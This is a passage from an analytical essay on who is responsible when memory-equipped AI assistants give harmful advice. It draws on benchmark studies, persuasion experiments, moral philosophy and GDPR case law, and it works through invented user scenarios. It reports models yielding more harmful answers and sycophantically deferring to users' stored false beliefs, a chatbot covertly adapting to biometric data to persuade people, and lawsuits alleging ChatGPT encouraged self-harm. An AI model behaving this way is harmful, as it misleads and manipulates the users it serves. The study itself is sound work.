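| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 22.2% | 13.6 points | 158% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 30.9% | 21.9 points | 244% |

The absolute rise is the difference between the rates of harmful responses with and without memories. The relative rise divides that difference by the rate without memories, so it looks large when a model was already fairly safe. Qwen3-8B had a larger relative rise than GPT-4o but fewer additional harmful responses. The paper's headline result, an increase of 15.8 to 243.7 percent, is relative. The absolute rise is more useful for estimating how many more harmful responses memory would produce. Either measure can mislead if it is reported without the starting rate, since GPT-4o-mini has the smallest rise partly because it already had the highest rate without memories.

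The memories seem to affect answers through their meaning, not just by making the input longer. When Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money worries or depression, GPT-4o's harmful responses rose mainly for requests related to that theme. When they added a reminder not to use personal information to justify an unsafe request, GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful responses with MemOS fell from 28.7 to 19.6 percent, which they take as evidence that intent legitimation was the main cause. But 19.6 percent is lower than the same model's rate with no memories, so the reminder probably also made it generally more cautious.

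The risk varied by user. In a harder version of the test, the researchers rephrased the harmful requests to suit each person's life. Harmful responses increased most for Deborah, an invented user who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant emotionally. Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routines, had the lowest rate. Users in all these tests do ask for something harmful, so they contribute more than their memories, but it would be odd to blame Deborah for telling an assistant about a bereavement.

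The two benchmarks give conflicting results on which memory system is safest. In PS-Bench, Mem0 had the lowest rate of harmful responses for four of the five models, all except GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because Mem0 stores more abstract memories than the other systems. In MIST, Mem0 was the worst of the three products on moral questions for every model. Both results make sense if brief, abstract entries contain fewer details that could make a harmful request seem justified, but also leave out corrections that would have put a mistaken belief in context. A user choosing memory software would therefore need to know which of these failures was the greater risk for her.

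### The same memories given to different models

PersistBench, by Pulipaka and colleagues, skipped the extraction step and gave 18 models identical lists of memories. In 200 cases, a stored belief or a detail about the user could distort an answer that should have been objective. Models failed these sycophancy tests at rates from 59 percent for GPT-5.2 to 100 percent for three others, with a median of about 98 percent. Another 200 cases tested whether memories from one part of a user's life affected answers about another, such as school experiences turning up in a medical reply. GPT-5.2 failed 4 percent of these cases, and a version of Qwen3-235B failed 91 percent.

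The researchers used an automated search to find cases that reliably made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any of a model's three tries went wrong. The resulting failure rates therefore don't measure how often an ordinary reply would go wrong. For example, a model with an independent one-in-three chance of failing each try would get a failure rate of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. The differences between models are more informative, because every model had the same memories and the same scoring.

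PersistBench also shows why filtering memories is difficult. When the researchers retrieved only entries that closely matched the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 percent. But the models then failed to properly use helpful memories in 97 percent of the cases that called for them, up from 20 percent.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results that conflict with MIST, in which giving the model the full past conversation made little difference. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B's answers matched the user's mistaken memory in 27.4 percent of cases when the model had not seen that memory. This rose to 44.7 percent when it read the full conversation, and to between 44.5 and 64.7 percent across the seven memory systems tested. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, the rate rose from 18.7 to 32.7 percent with the full conversation.

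Part of the reason is probably what the conversations contained. The simulated assistant in MIST corrected the user several times, so a model that read the full conversation also read the corrections. In MemSyco-Bench, the user's beliefs and habits came up as natural remarks, so there were fewer corrections for extraction to leave out. Differences between the models could also matter. Extraction seems to do the most harm when the conversation already corrects the user's mistake, and its effect seems to depend more on the model when the conversation doesn't.

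Xiang and colleagues also found that, with three of the memory systems, 61 to 62 percent of Qwen3-8B's errors occurred after the software had retrieved the relevant memory. This suggests that the model misused information it had, but the extraction step may still be partly at fault, since a relevant entry can lack the detail that would have prevented the error. A cleaner comparison comes from a task in which the past conversation contained both verified evidence and a conflicting user preference, such as a favorite laptop with worse specifications than another. Given the full conversation, Qwen3-8B answered correctly in 0.7 percent of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 59.7 percent.

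Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash "Are you sure?" after its answers lowered its average performance in every setup tested. Directly instructing the model to be careful with memory helped it follow evidence over preferences when it had the full conversation, but made it worse at using the preferences it should have used.

None of these experiments includes a model from the second half of 2026. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February, and by July OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 Sol its flagship model there. The failure rates may well have fallen since, and GPT-5.2 already did much better than GPT-4o in PersistBench. Lower rates would not support the third premise, because if a newer model gives a better answer from the same entries, the entries alone did not explain the old answer.

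### Personal data and persuasion

Personal context can also help an assistant change a user's mind, although experiments have produced conflicting results about how much it helps. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had basic demographic information about its opponent. In larger studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring messages to personal data made them only slightly more persuasive. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe this dispute in *Sensed but Not Told* and add another experiment.

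Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. The striking result from Salvi and colleagues compares GPT-4, given personal data, with human debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues compared tailored AI messages with strong generic ones, which tests more directly what the data add. A model's advantage over human debaters could easily come mostly from its skill at arguing. Demographic facts may also be of limited use, since a person's age or education is a poor guide to which arguments will persuade them. A context store can contain a user's fears, plans and past decisions, so the small effects of demographic targeting may not apply to it. The *Annie, Are You Okay?* experiment, which tailored arguments to people's circumstances, gives some reason to expect larger effects.

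Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (the average was 0.02 standard deviations), though results varied a lot between studies. Only one of the 12 comparisons, from Salvi and colleagues with 300 participants, gave the AI personal data, so the combined result provides almost no evidence about how much a context store helps a persuader.

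Wei and colleagues tested the effect of giving a chatbot data that people do not knowingly communicate. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without saying so. Before participants knew about the adaptation, they rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 for persuasiveness on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Across all conversations, participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 with sensing and 12 of the 46 without.

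The sample is small, and the experiment introduced the data and the instruction together, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the data. In a preliminary test that separated the two, four researchers judged whether the chatbot's replies had adapted to a person's emotions. They saw adaptation in 2.8 percent of judgments when the model had only the data, 15.1 percent when it had only the instruction, and 99.6 percent when it had both. The test measured visible adaptation, not persuasion, but it suggests that personal data may have little effect until someone designs a system to use them.

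### Dividing a bad reply among its causes

The experiments can show how much the result changes when the store's contents, the memory software or the model changes and the other two stay the same. They don't show what percentage of a bad reply comes from each.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's retraction of her mistake | GPT-5.2, Mem0, a critical assistant | Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% |
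| The memory product | GPT-5.2, the same chats | Sycophancy on moral questions ranged from 18.1% to 41.2% |
| The model | Mem0, the same chats | Sycophancy on moral questions ranged from about 40% to 70% |
| The model | The same lists of memories | Memories affected unrelated answers in 4% to 91% of cases |

All three clearly matter, but these ranges cannot be added up into shares, because the sizes depend on which products, models and cases the researchers included. The causes also interact, so the share assigned to each depends on which change is counted first, and nothing in the data favors one order over the other. In MIST, using memories in place of an ordinary chat raised sycophancy on moral questions by 25.5 points, from 5.7 to 31.2 percent. If the switch to extracted entries is counted first, extraction accounts for 14.3 of those points, or 56 percent. If the change in presentation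 is counted first, extraction accounts for only 9.8 points, or 38 percent.

That calculation also leaves out the user's original mistake. Without context, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong moral option in only about 1 percent of the cases it had first answered correctly, so nearly all the sycophantic answers depended on something the user had said. Many depended just as much on the memory software or the model. The third premise is therefore false as a general claim.

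The balance differs among Dana's variants. Variant C is closest to MIST, because the software kept her mistake and lost the correction. In variant B, the software also produced the contents, so even a reply that followed them exactly would reflect the software's design. In variant D, the model needed some way to tell a stranger's sentence from Dana's own.

Variant A is the strongest case for the third premise, since Dana typed both entries and there was no correction for the software to lose. But a different model given the same two entries might have told her to call her doctor before stopping a blood thinner. It is uncertain how likely that is, because the MIST entries recorded users' beliefs, whereas Dana had also told the assistant not to argue with her. Such a direct instruction could affect the answer more than a mistaken belief would, and a provider can decide in advance how far its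 model should obey it when a user's health is at stake.

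## Whether holding the store makes the user responsible

In variant A of Dana's case, she typed the false statement about her doctor and the instruction to back her decisions, and the assistant then encouraged her to stop her blood thinner. The fourth premise is that whoever controls what explains a harm is responsible for it, and no one else is. If Dana's entries did explain the reply, it would follow that she is to blame for the second clot and the provider is not.

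"Blame" is an awkward word for someone who has hurt only herself. Philosophers mostly discuss blame for wronging other people. That kind of blame might have applied if Dana had used the store to manage her father's medicines and he had had the clot. When the store's owner is the person injured, blaming her mainly means telling her that she has no complaint against anyone else.

### Control, knowledge and a fair chance

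Porter and colleagues hold that people are to blame for a harm only if they caused it, could foresee it and could have chosen otherwise. Most accounts of moral responsibility share these conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) develop the last condition, arguing that people are to blame only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. That opportunity requires both the capacity to recognize reasons and act on them and a situation that lets the person use that capacity.

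Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's version of the theory cannot account for people who do not know that they are doing wrong. Dana was ignorant of simpler things, what her doctor had said and what her store contained, but her ignorance matters enough that knowledge should be treated separately.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that exact mistake, as long as she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Dana could likewise be negligent without having predicted the assistant's reply. But the same standard applies to the provider, which has far more reason than she does to know that models defer to stored beliefs.

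A useful comparison is Theo, another invented user, who writes novels as a hobby and has typed a standing instruction: "Praise everything I write. I know you won't mean it." The assistant tells him his latest manuscript is ready to publish, and he spends $4,000 printing copies that nobody buys.

| Case | Control over the entries | Knowledge of the risk | Fair chance to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
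| A | She wrote both | She knew the entries, but not that one was false | Good: she could have reread the letter or called the clinic |
| B | She could have deleted them | She never saw them | Poor: nothing prompted her to look |
| C | She could have deleted them | She thought she had fixed the mistake | Poor: she had already corrected it once |
| D | She chose to save the document | It depends on whether she read it | Moderate: she could have read it, but might not expect an assistant to obey it |
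| Theo | He wrote the instruction | He knew the praise would be unreliable | Good: he could have asked anyone else |

Theo meets every condition, and it is hard to see how the provider wronged him, but his responsibility has limits. If he mentioned chest pains and the assistant praised his calm attitude, he could fairly object that he had asked only for compliments on his novels.

In all four variants, Dana also made the final decision to stop the medicine, and she could have done so without a store. That decision counts against her most in variants B, C and D, where she had not misread the clinic's letter and had reason to know that her doctor had promised only a review. But in variant C she had told the assistant this, and her correction was lost. When the assistant then congratulated her, she could reasonably have thought that it had taken the review into account and found no problem.

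### The case for holding users responsible

Adults are entitled to make choices that others consider unwise. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes the customization of the 1990s, when people chose their own ringtones and homepages, as "transparent and voluntary." A store that its owner writes herself restores some of that transparency and choice. If she asks an assistant to support her decisions and it keeps questioning them, it treats her as less than an adult.

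The user's consent strengthens the case for holding her responsible. When a competent adult knowingly accepts a risk to herself, such as by climbing a mountain or refusing medical treatment, those who helped her have usually done her no wrong. A shop that sells climbing gear, for example, is not normally to blame for the dangers of the mountain.

A user who insists that the provider must not keep, inspect or edit her store also has little ground to complain that the provider failed to notice a false entry. Providers already plead ignorance about users whose conversations they hold. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned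 and had no duty to warn. A provider that sees only a few entries at a time would have a stronger version of this defense.

Users might be worse off too if providers were responsible for everything. A cautious company would protect itself by ignoring standing instructions and adding warnings to every reply, so people who wanted a store in order to shape their assistant couldn't do so.

These arguments succeed for Theo. They also leave Dana partly responsible in variant A, because she misread a letter about a serious drug and then told her assistant not to argue. They are much weaker when the user did not write the entries. ITIF's own history describes a shift from users telling systems what they want to systems learning about users from their behavior, and most assistant memory is now built from behavior.

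Consent also requires information that users often lack, such as whether a memory they deleted is really gone. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, the AI policy researcher Bogen argues that people who cannot understand or control how a system uses their information cannot make informed decisions about their own safety.

Even in variant A, Dana probably did not consent to the risk that mattered. She asked for support, and probably never considered that the assistant might take this as a reason not to mention her doctor. Similarly, a patient who asks her doctor to stop lecturing her about her weight has not agreed to let the doctor keep quiet about a dangerous drug interaction.

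People should answer for what they control, and in variant A the user controls the words in the store. But the provider controlled how its model responded when someone with a history of clots talked about stopping a blood thinner. The provider did not need to inspect the store to detect the danger, because the model had her message and the entries she released.

### Many hands

When many people contribute to a result in many ways, it is hard to find who is responsible. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages that she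 ignored them. Each failure might have been harmless without the others, so investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

Dana's case involves fewer people but has the same structure. The provider can blame her entries, she can blame the memory software, and its developer can blame the model for agreeing too readily. Holding Dana responsible because she owns the store would settle the dispute, but there is little other reason to do it. As Thompson explains, being one cause of an outcome does not make someone responsible for all of it.

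One party's fault also does not cancel another's. If two drivers both run red lights and collide, proving that one was careless does not clear the other. So the words "and others do not" in the fourth premise are false as a general rule, although in a particular case, such as Theo's, the others may have done nothing wrong.

Thompson also rejects the defense "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." A company could argue that rival models would have encouraged Dana too. But if that excused one company, it would excuse the others too, and nobody would be responsible.

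A defender of the premise can reply that shared responsibility is too vague to be useful. People who share responsibility with everyone else may not feel obliged to act, a danger Thompson himself recognizes. Naming the owner at least gives one person a reason to be careful.

He answers by describing the outcome more precisely. Perhaps nobody is responsible for "the clot" as a whole, but the false entry, the dropped correction, the obedience to a supplement seller's sentence and the failure to mention a doctor are separate failures. Far fewer people could have prevented each one, and Dana could have prevented only some of them.

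### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to an accident, it can be hard to blame any one of them, but people often blame whoever was nearest, as with the safety driver in the Uber crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position. The term comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but here the technological system is protected at the expense of its nearest human operator.

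One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems, including the design of the control room, but still wrote in its report that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

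To someone examining the case afterward, the owner of a context store seems to have had control because she could edit it, even if she had no sign that an entry needed editing. Dana in variant B had no more indication of the false entry than the operators had of the falling water. She was also the one injured, so she would bear both the harm and the blame for it.

The comparison is imperfect. Elish accepts that the operators' actions helped to cause the accident and made it worse, so a person in a crumple zone may still be partly to blame. The operators also worked in a control room that others had designed, while a user can choose a different store or none. This second objection is fair for an engineer like Wakita, who wrote his own memory server, but much weaker for a user whose store came with her health insurance and whose app would not open without it.

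How much care to expect of users may also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, which spread much faster than he expected. Worms were new then, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent. Today nobody would accept the excuse that he hadn't foreseen how fast it would spread. Context stores are still new to nearly everyone, so an ordinary user who fails to foresee how a stored sentence will affect an assistant is easier to excuse now than she may be in ten years.

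### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that efficiency favors putting the cost of accidents on the party that can avoid them most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. If nobody knows which party that is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily get the least-cost avoider to act. A provider can remind or pay millions of users to check their entries, while a single user can hardly pay a provider to retrain its model.

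Invented figures show how the cost of preventing harm can differ between users and the provider. Suppose a million users keep notes about prescription drugs, and 200 a year receive dangerous advice because an entry in their notes is false. If every user spent an hour a year checking, and an hour is worth $20, the total cost would be $20 million. If that prevented half the cases, the cost would be $200,000 per case prevented. Suppose the provider could instead spend $3 million a year to make its model suggest calling a doctor before anyone stops a prescribed drug. If that prevented 150 cases, the cost would be $20,000 per case prevented.

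Some users would find the suggestion annoying. If that annoyance were valued at a dollar per user, the provider's cost per case would rise to about $26,700. It would have to reach $27 per user before the two methods cost the same. The provider's method costs less because one change to a model reaches everyone, while the alternative requires a million people to each check their own store.

But the provider does not know what Dana's doctor said. In variant A, she could have found the error by rereading one letter, which no company could have done as easily. The least-cost avoider therefore depends on the failure. It was Dana for the false entry, the provider for the reply that did not mention her doctor, and probably the developer of the memory software for the lost correction in variant C.

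This principle is about costs, and it can conflict with ordinary ideas of fault. The Federalist Society, an American legal organization, gives the example of a household that might have to move away from a polluting factory, even though the household was bothering nobody. Calabresi and Melamed themselves treat efficiency as only one consideration, alongside the distribution of wealth and other reasons of justice. So the provider is not blameworthy just because it could prevent harm cheaply. There is reason to blame it when it knew of a serious risk, could have reduced it at little cost, and chose not to.

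### Users who cannot look after a store

The people who most need accurate entries may be the least able to maintain them. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that, because it lacked safeguards, ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The case did not involve a context store, but if someone in his condition kept one, he might write every line himself and believe all of it. The first two premises would then be true in a strong sense, but he would be unable to notice what was wrong.

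Brink and Nelkin hold that conduct is attributable to a person when it reflects her will, but that she is accountable for it only if she also had a fair opportunity to do otherwise. A serious mental illness can take away that opportunity. An entry in the data store can therefore reflect exactly what the user thinks without making the user accountable for the results.

Supporters of user responsibility can reply that most adults are competent, and that a provider would have to examine everyone's mental state to find those who are not. Both points are sound, but many protections can depend on the topic and don't require assessing the user. An assistant can tell anyone who wants to stop a blood thinner to speak to a doctor first, and a competent user only has to read one extra sentence. Delusions are harder to handle because the assistant has to infer the user's condition from the conversation,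 which does conflict with privacy.

### Profit, control and income

Another objection is that whoever profits from an activity should be liable for the damage it causes. The argument arose when an Italian court convicted three Google executives over a video of students assaulting a disabled person, which the students had uploaded to Google's video service. Critics of the verdict said a platform could not realistically approve every upload. Others thought it would be immoral to exempt Google from liability for damage that its profitable business had caused. An appeals court later acquitted the executives.

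Assistant providers also gain from personal context. Bogen points out that language models are fairly interchangeable, so a company can use what it knows about its customers to keep them from leaving. A portable store weakens that advantage, but the provider still earns money from subscriptions.

One reply is that users benefit too, that making a profit is not wrong, and that a company would recover the cost through higher prices, so careful users would pay for careless ones. This seems right about blame. Profit is a better reason for making the provider bear the costs, because it can spread a rare loss over millions of customers and Dana cannot. A provider can be responsible for costs without being to blame. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, argues that being at fault is only one way to become responsible for a bad outcome. But Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*,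 describes a widespread view that how fair it is to make someone pay compensation depends on her responsibility for the harm. On that view, profit alone would not settle who should pay.

Control and profit can also belong to different parties. In *Beyond Provenance*, Chen, Qin and Lin (2026) model a market in which buyers pay to use an AI memory of a particular person. Control rights determine who decides how widely to license the memory, and income rights determine who gets the revenue. Suppose that each use exposes the person to harm worth a fifth of the most any buyer would pay, and that she receives a share of revenue but no separate fee. In the basic version of the model, if the platform decides, it licenses the memory to 50 percent of potential buyers whether her share is 50 or 80 percent, so a larger share does not make up for lacking the right to decide. If she decides, she licenses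 it to 30 percent of them when her share is 50 percent and 37.5 percent when it is 80 percent.

The model also assumes that a memory stays accurate only if both the person and the platform work on it. If either one owns it outright, the other has no reason to contribute, so dividing the rights can work better than giving them all to either one. Changing the named owner has little effect unless the memory can move between services and the person notices how others use it. These are theoretical results for a market where everyone has complete information, and the model treats fines separately. They do not show who is to blame, but they are a good reason not to infer control from legal title.

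### Dividing responsibility in advance

The participants in the Global Memory Workshop, who want users to govern their own context, saw the danger of leaving these questions until after an injury. Their report argues that because a portable memory lasts for years and moves between systems, one error could spread through many of them. For this reason, Stanford HAI warns against shifting risk onto users, especially in education and health. It calls for an allocation of liability, limits on purpose and secondary use, consent that users can withdraw, and records that others can audit.

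The report does not propose how to allocate liability, and a closing note explains that the workshop was not designed to produce policy guidance. The report leaves open what shared framework should apply when a memory is wrong and how to define accountability for AI-related harm. It also raises a case that fits the four premises badly, in which schools choose learning tools and "consent" on behalf of students and families. A child's store could then contain entries written by a teacher's software under permissions that neither the child nor her parents gave.

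One starting point is Thompson's proposal that organizations give named people the job of monitoring a system and correcting its faults, so that everyone knows in advance who has failed if the work isn't done. For an assistant, someone at the provider might answer for how the model handles dangerous requests, and someone at the memory company for whether corrections are kept. Users could answer for statements they had written or knowingly approved. Thompson adds that overseers need both independence and detailed knowledge, which are hard to combine. The provider's staff know the model best but work for the company, while an outside reviewer may be unable to see the entries the model read.

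## Who counts as the data controller

European data protection law already does part of what Thompson proposes by deciding in advance who must look after personal data. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, places most of the duties on the "controller." If the owner of a context store were its controller, she would owe legal duties to the people her notes describe, and the assistant's provider could cite the law to argue that the store was her responsibility.

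### Deciding why and how

A controller is whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person (the "data subject"). Processing includes collecting, storing, consulting, disclosing and erasing data, so reading a single entry from a store counts. Controllers who decide together are joint controllers and must agree on who does what. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf.

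Suppose a clinic pays a company to host its patient records. The company stores the records, but the clinic decides whether to keep them and what to use them for, so the clinic is the controller and the company is its processor. The clinic has to use the data fairly and for stated purposes, keep it accurate and secure, answer patients' requests, and be able to show that it does all of this. The company mainly has to follow the clinic's instructions, protect the data and tell the clinic about any breach.

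Who counts as the controller depends more on actual influence than on the names a contract gives the parties. A processor that starts deciding purposes for itself becomes a controller. According to Pandit (2023), in *Making Sense of Solid for Data Governance and GDPR*, a processor can still make technical choices as long as it stays within its agreement with the controller.

The GDPR does not apply to what an individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity." Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists letters, address books and social networking as examples, provided they have no connection to a professional or commercial activity. Under the same recital, the GDPR still covers controllers and processors that provide the means for such activity. Someone who posts photographs of friends may therefore be exempt while the social network is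 not. Similarly, a user's exemption does not extend to the company that hosts her context store or the one that offers her assistant.

### A camera, a fan page and a Like button

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has set the limits of these roles in a handful of cases. *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014) concerned a Czech man who put up a camera at his house after strangers had attacked his family over several years. The camera recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. After someone broke a window, the recording helped the police identify two suspects. One of them questioned whether the camera was legal, and the Czech data protection office found that Ryneš had recorded passers-by without informing them or getting their consent.

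The Court held that the household exemption must be read narrowly and does not cover a camera that films even part of a public space. The ordinary rules therefore applied to the camera. It could still be lawful under them, since a national court could take into account the owner's interest in protecting his family. The Court was interpreting the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the wording of the exemption is the same.

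Under the judgment, letters and address books also stay within the exemption, even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives. A user's typed notes about her friends are much like an address book. If she wore glasses that recorded everyone she met and filed the results in her store, her situation would be closer to the facts in Ryneš.

In the second case, Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, ran a Facebook fan page that collected data about its visitors. The CJEU held in *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018) that the company shared responsibility for that processing, although it had no copy of the data. A month later, the Court also held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community was a joint controller of the notes its door-to-door preachers took, whether or not it ever saw them, because it had organized and encouraged the preaching.

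Encryption that prevents a store operator from reading the entries is therefore not enough to free the operator from a controller's duties. But by the reasoning of the fan page decision, a user who connects an assistant to a context store might also become a joint controller, just as a company can by setting up a page on someone else's platform.

*Fashion ID*, decided in July 2019, limited that risk. An online clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. As Janssen, Cobbe and colleagues explain in *Decentralized data processing* (2020), the Court divided the processing into stages and held that a party is a controller only for the stages whose purposes and means it helps determine. The retailer shared responsibility for collecting the data and passing them on, but not for what Facebook did with them afterward.

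With a context store, releasing an entry to an assistant and using that entry to write a reply are separate stages. A court that found the user to be a joint controller of the release would not have to find that she was also a controller of what the provider's system then did with the entry.

### Whether people can be controllers of their own data

Some store operators have tried to use their terms of service to settle who the controller is. The 2020 terms of the Hub of All Things, a British venture, made users "the controller and processor" of the data in their stores and told them to keep the data accurate. The company said it was neither. Mydex said it could not see its members' data and held the developers of connected apps responsible. Janssen and colleagues point out that nobody can be both controller and processor of the same data, and that lack of access to the data is no defense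 after the Jehovah's Witnesses case.

Whether the law could nevertheless make users controllers is disputed. Edwards, Finck and colleagues (2019), in *Data subjects as data controllers*, thought that it probably did. They wrote a month before the *Fashion ID* judgment, when the fan page case suggested that almost anyone who made processing possible could be a joint controller. They also doubted that the household exemption would help people who used outside services or processed data about visitors to their homes. They called the treatment of users as controllers a worrying trend that would burden people for adopting technology meant to protect their privacy. The French data protection authority had also argued, in guidance on blockchains, that people could be controllers of data about themselves.

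Janssen and colleagues reply that the exemption will usually cover people who use a personal data store privately. Unlike the old directive, Recital 18 mentions online activity, so sending data to a cloud service cannot by itself take someone outside the exemption. They also note that Ryneš was the only possible controller of his recordings, so exempting him would have left the people he filmed with no protection. With a personal data store, a company can usually take on the controller's duties, so there is less reason to read the exemption narrowly.

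Edwards and colleagues argue that even if the exemption fails, a user should not be the controller of data about herself. The GDPR protects people by giving them rights against someone else, and a person who was both data subject and controller would have to assert her rights against herself. This argument relies on the law's purpose, but the GDPR's definition of a controller includes any "natural or legal person" and makes no exception for data subjects, so a court that followed the text could disagree. Six years after Edwards and colleagues, Ducuing (2025) was still asking the question in *The Data Control without Controllership Conundrum*.

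The argument about an alternative controller seems right for hosted stores, but it weakens as the user runs more of the system herself. If both the store and the model run on her own computer, there may be no company to take on the controller's duties. A friend who appears in her notes would then be in much the same position as the people filmed on the footpath in Ryneš, except that typed notes are easier to treat as private correspondence.

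To find out when a store operator is a controller, Janssen and colleagues invented three stores and applied the case law to them.

| Invented store | What its operator does | Likely role of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| PDS-Cloud | Hosts the store, approves apps and takes a fee for each transfer of data | Joint controller with the app's developer for the transfers |
| PDS-Physical | Supplies a device for the home and takes a share when users pay for apps | Joint controller for the processing from which it earns that share |
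| PDS-Source | Publishes free software that users run themselves | Probably not a controller |

In all three, a developer that processes users' data for its own commercial purposes is a controller. By that reasoning, a company that offers an assistant to the public is also a controller, since it chooses the model, the instructions and what to keep from each conversation.

An operator's role depends heavily on how it makes money, and it is unclear in the common case where the operator charges users a flat monthly fee and takes no money from assistants. Such an operator could still be a controller for its own purposes, such as usage statistics. For the users' notes, it looks more like a processor, but the user it works for is exempt. Recital 18 keeps such a processor subject to the law but doesn't explain whose instructions it should document or how an exempt user should supervise it.

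Pandit takes a position between the two groups. In his analysis of Solid, a user who controls her pod's server and software should count as the controller of its storage, but one who signs up for a ready-made pod should not. He does not consider a user the controller of what an app does with the pod just because she can grant and withdraw access, since the app normally determines the purpose. Pandit also thinks it would be "outright nonsensical" to make people serve privacy notices on themselves. He would hold a self-hosting user responsible only for what she actually decides, much as a hotel guest is responsible for leaving the room door unlocked.

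### Requests, corrections and breaches

These roles determine who has to act when someone wants to see their data, an entry is wrong, or data leaks. The table assumes that the assistant is a commercial product, its operator is a controller, and the user is exempt.

| Setup | Access request | Correction | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted store | The operator for the store, the provider for what it received | Each company for its own copy | The company whose systems failed |
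| A store on the user's machine | The provider, for what it received | The user edits the file, and the provider corrects its copy | The provider for its own systems, nobody for the user's machine |
| A store with facts about friends | Any company that is a controller of those facts | The same company, for its own copy | The same company |

**A hosted store.** Suppose Dana lives in the EU and a company like PDS-Cloud hosts her store. After her second clot, she asks the assistant's provider for her data. The provider has a month to respond, or three if the request is complex, and normally cannot charge her. It must give her a copy, explain why it was using the data and who received them, and pass on "any available information" about the source of any data it did not collect from her. In variant D, this could reveal that the instruction to support her choices came from the seller's document,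 but only if the store or the provider had recorded the text's source.

The provider might also have nothing left to give her if it deletes the retrieved entries after each reply. Deletion protects her privacy, but it also removes the data she would need to learn why the assistant advised her to stop. Edwards and colleagues worried that decentralized systems would let controllers make themselves unable to provide such data.

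Dana may also need to know whom to ask. Pandit points out that Solid does not require an app to identify the legal entity behind it, so a user could have a record of granting access without knowing which company to contact. The Human Context Protocol's rule that every assistant must prove its identity would help if the proof identifies a company and not just a web address.

Dana can ask either company to correct its copy of the entry about her doctor, and a company that does so must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If she edits the entry herself, this duty probably does not apply, because it covers corrections that a controller makes. The mistake could then remain in an old conversation on the provider's servers even after she has corrected her store.

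Pandit suggests using the pod itself to send corrections to the companies concerned. He goes too far in saying that a controller must accept a data subject's changes, which would make the user's version authoritative. The right to rectification covers inaccurate data, and the GDPR lets a controller check accuracy when someone disputes it. In variant A the error was Dana's own, so treating her version as final would have protected the false entry. The law also requires controllers to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without waiting for a request. This duty applies most strongly in variants B and C, where software produced the error.

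If someone breaks into the hosted store, the operator must report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The operator must also tell Dana if the risk to her is high. An operator that was only a processor would report to its controller instead. A breach requires a failure of security, so the false entry is not itself a breach, because memory software can lose a correction while working as designed.

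In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only when the risk is high. They would also let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might try to use this against someone like Dana, who wants her records partly to find out whether she has a claim. The proposed amendments would not change the definition of a controller.

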